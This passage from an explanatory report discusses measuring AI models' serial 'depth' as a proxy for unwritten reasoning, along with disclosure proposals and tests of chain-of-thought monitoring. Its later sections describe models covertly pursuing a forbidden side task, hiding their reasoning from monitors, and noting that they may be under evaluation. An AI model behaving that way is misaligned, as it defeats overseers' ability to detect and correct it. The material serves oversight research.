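where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model keeps for each token, T is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens. The two logarithms are 12 and 17, so the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Running all the layers twice would double it to 9,840.

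Depth figures are comparable only if they use the same counting method. Redwood gets 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490, mainly because Redwood allows each elementary operation to do more. Redwood therefore suggests reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth.

Depth has grown slowly in ordinary models. Redwood finds that among open models it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, and estimates that it would grow by about 22% a year if training computation continued to grow fivefold a year. At that rate depth would double every three to four years, so a sudden doubling from one model to the next would stand out clearly.

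The slow growth in depth is also the main objection to relying on depth alone. Two-hop scores have risen steeply, probably with little help from extra depth. Some developers train models to do several previously written steps in one forward pass, which reduces what the model needs to write but leaves Redwood's measure unchanged. With more training, Yao and colleagues' small network also learned to follow 4-hop chains at a fixed depth. A multi-hop test would detect such changes, so the two measurements complement each other.

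The measure can also give a high value for harmless reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high partly because every layer runs a long, repetitive normalisation. That calculation handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can't hide reasoning. Redwood Research acknowledges this flaw in the definition. Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, is a harder case. Its attention mechanism carries an internal state along the text, which Redwood finds somewhat concerning, though less concerning than the same depth from stacked layers.

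Agents that exchange internal states can also combine a lot of computation without adding much depth. For these agents, Redwood proposes measuring the total computation done with no readable text in between.

Pachocki has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood notes that the models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. Redwood thinks it is unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but says the public evidence is consistent with depth contributing a lot. Pachocki's forecast points to other causes, and a published figure for Astra's depth would help outsiders decide between these explanations.

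### The disclosure proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish independently verified reports of their models' depth, share evidence about how well overseers can monitor the models, and publish a policy on designs that allow more unwritten reasoning. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Covering prototypes matters because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products on it.

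Outside evaluators wouldn't necessarily need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks that interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false claims could be enough. The evaluators would also run their own monitoring experiments and publish the results, perhaps every six months. In the policy, a company would explain what evidence it requires before accepting a deeper design and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

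Redwood acknowledges that the reports would reveal some intellectual property but argues that the public interest outweighs this. Companies may well disagree, since competitors could learn from a depth figure that a looped design works at scale. The depth figure is also the easiest part of a report to verify, though it may be the least informative part for ordinary transformers.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes instead that companies let outsiders read chains of thought and report four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how often monitors detect problems, and how much the text helps monitors detect them. These indicators are closer than recall depth to what overseers want to know, but a company can measure them only after training. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed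 all four.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports part of Redwood's aim. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work until other ways of inspecting models offer similar insight. But it declines to recommend publishing internal chains of thought, because public scrutiny might lead developers to clean them up. Redwood's measure avoids a similar problem by not requiring legible text, since that requirement would reward companies for training the chain of thought to look like clean English.

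### Using a recall forecast

A recall forecast can help a company decide when to recheck its assumptions. Suppose its case for releasing a model depends on the claim that the model can't plan a certain multi-step task without writing out its reasoning. If recall is improving quickly, the company should retest that claim with each new model. Retesting on a fixed schedule would be riskier, because Astra's estimated time horizon without written reasoning was several times what the earlier trend predicted for its release date.

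Comparing a model's unwritten reasoning ability with its general ability would be more useful than the recall score alone. Redwood Research suggests making this comparison by building a second version of Epoch's capability index from tests that models take without a chain of thought. Suppose past models gained 5 points on the second index for every 10 on the first. A training method that added 10 points to the first and 12 to the second would have improved unwritten reasoning far more than usual, and the developer could investigate before using the method in a larger model. Multi-hop questions could be part of the second index. Outsiders can also run them on any commercial model that will answer without writing out its reasoning, whereas most other checks need the developer's cooperation.

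A recall forecast can't establish a threshold above which monitoring stops working, such as a 2-hop score of 80%. Nobody appears to have measured how monitors' success changes with multi-hop scores, and there is no obvious reason for it to change sharply at any particular score.

Testing the monitoring itself answers the question more directly. Balesni and colleagues recommended that researchers move beyond multi-hop questions and have AI agents attempt realistic tasks while another model reads their chains of thought. Redwood describes a version of this in which a model does an ordinary task while covertly pursuing a forbidden side task, and monitors try to catch it. Testers should run the monitors with and without the written reasoning, since the British result shows that reading it can make a monitor worse.

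The results of such tests depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's ability. A model that is only told to hide its reasoning may do it badly, which would make monitoring look safer than it is. Heavy extra training might instead teach the model to hide things it couldn't hide before. Redwood recommends testing at several levels of effort to get a range of results. Direct tests of reasoning without a chain of thought have the same weakness, since a model may not perform at its best when it has to answer at once.

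Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Exame reports that in an OpenAI study, six models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. This is a good reason to study misbehaviour in real deployments too. Redwood suggests checking whether the chain of thought in those cases spelled out the decision to misbehave, and looking for the largest reasoning step the model left unwritten. If those steps grew from one model to the next, developers would have direct evidence of the change that a recall forecast can only suggest.
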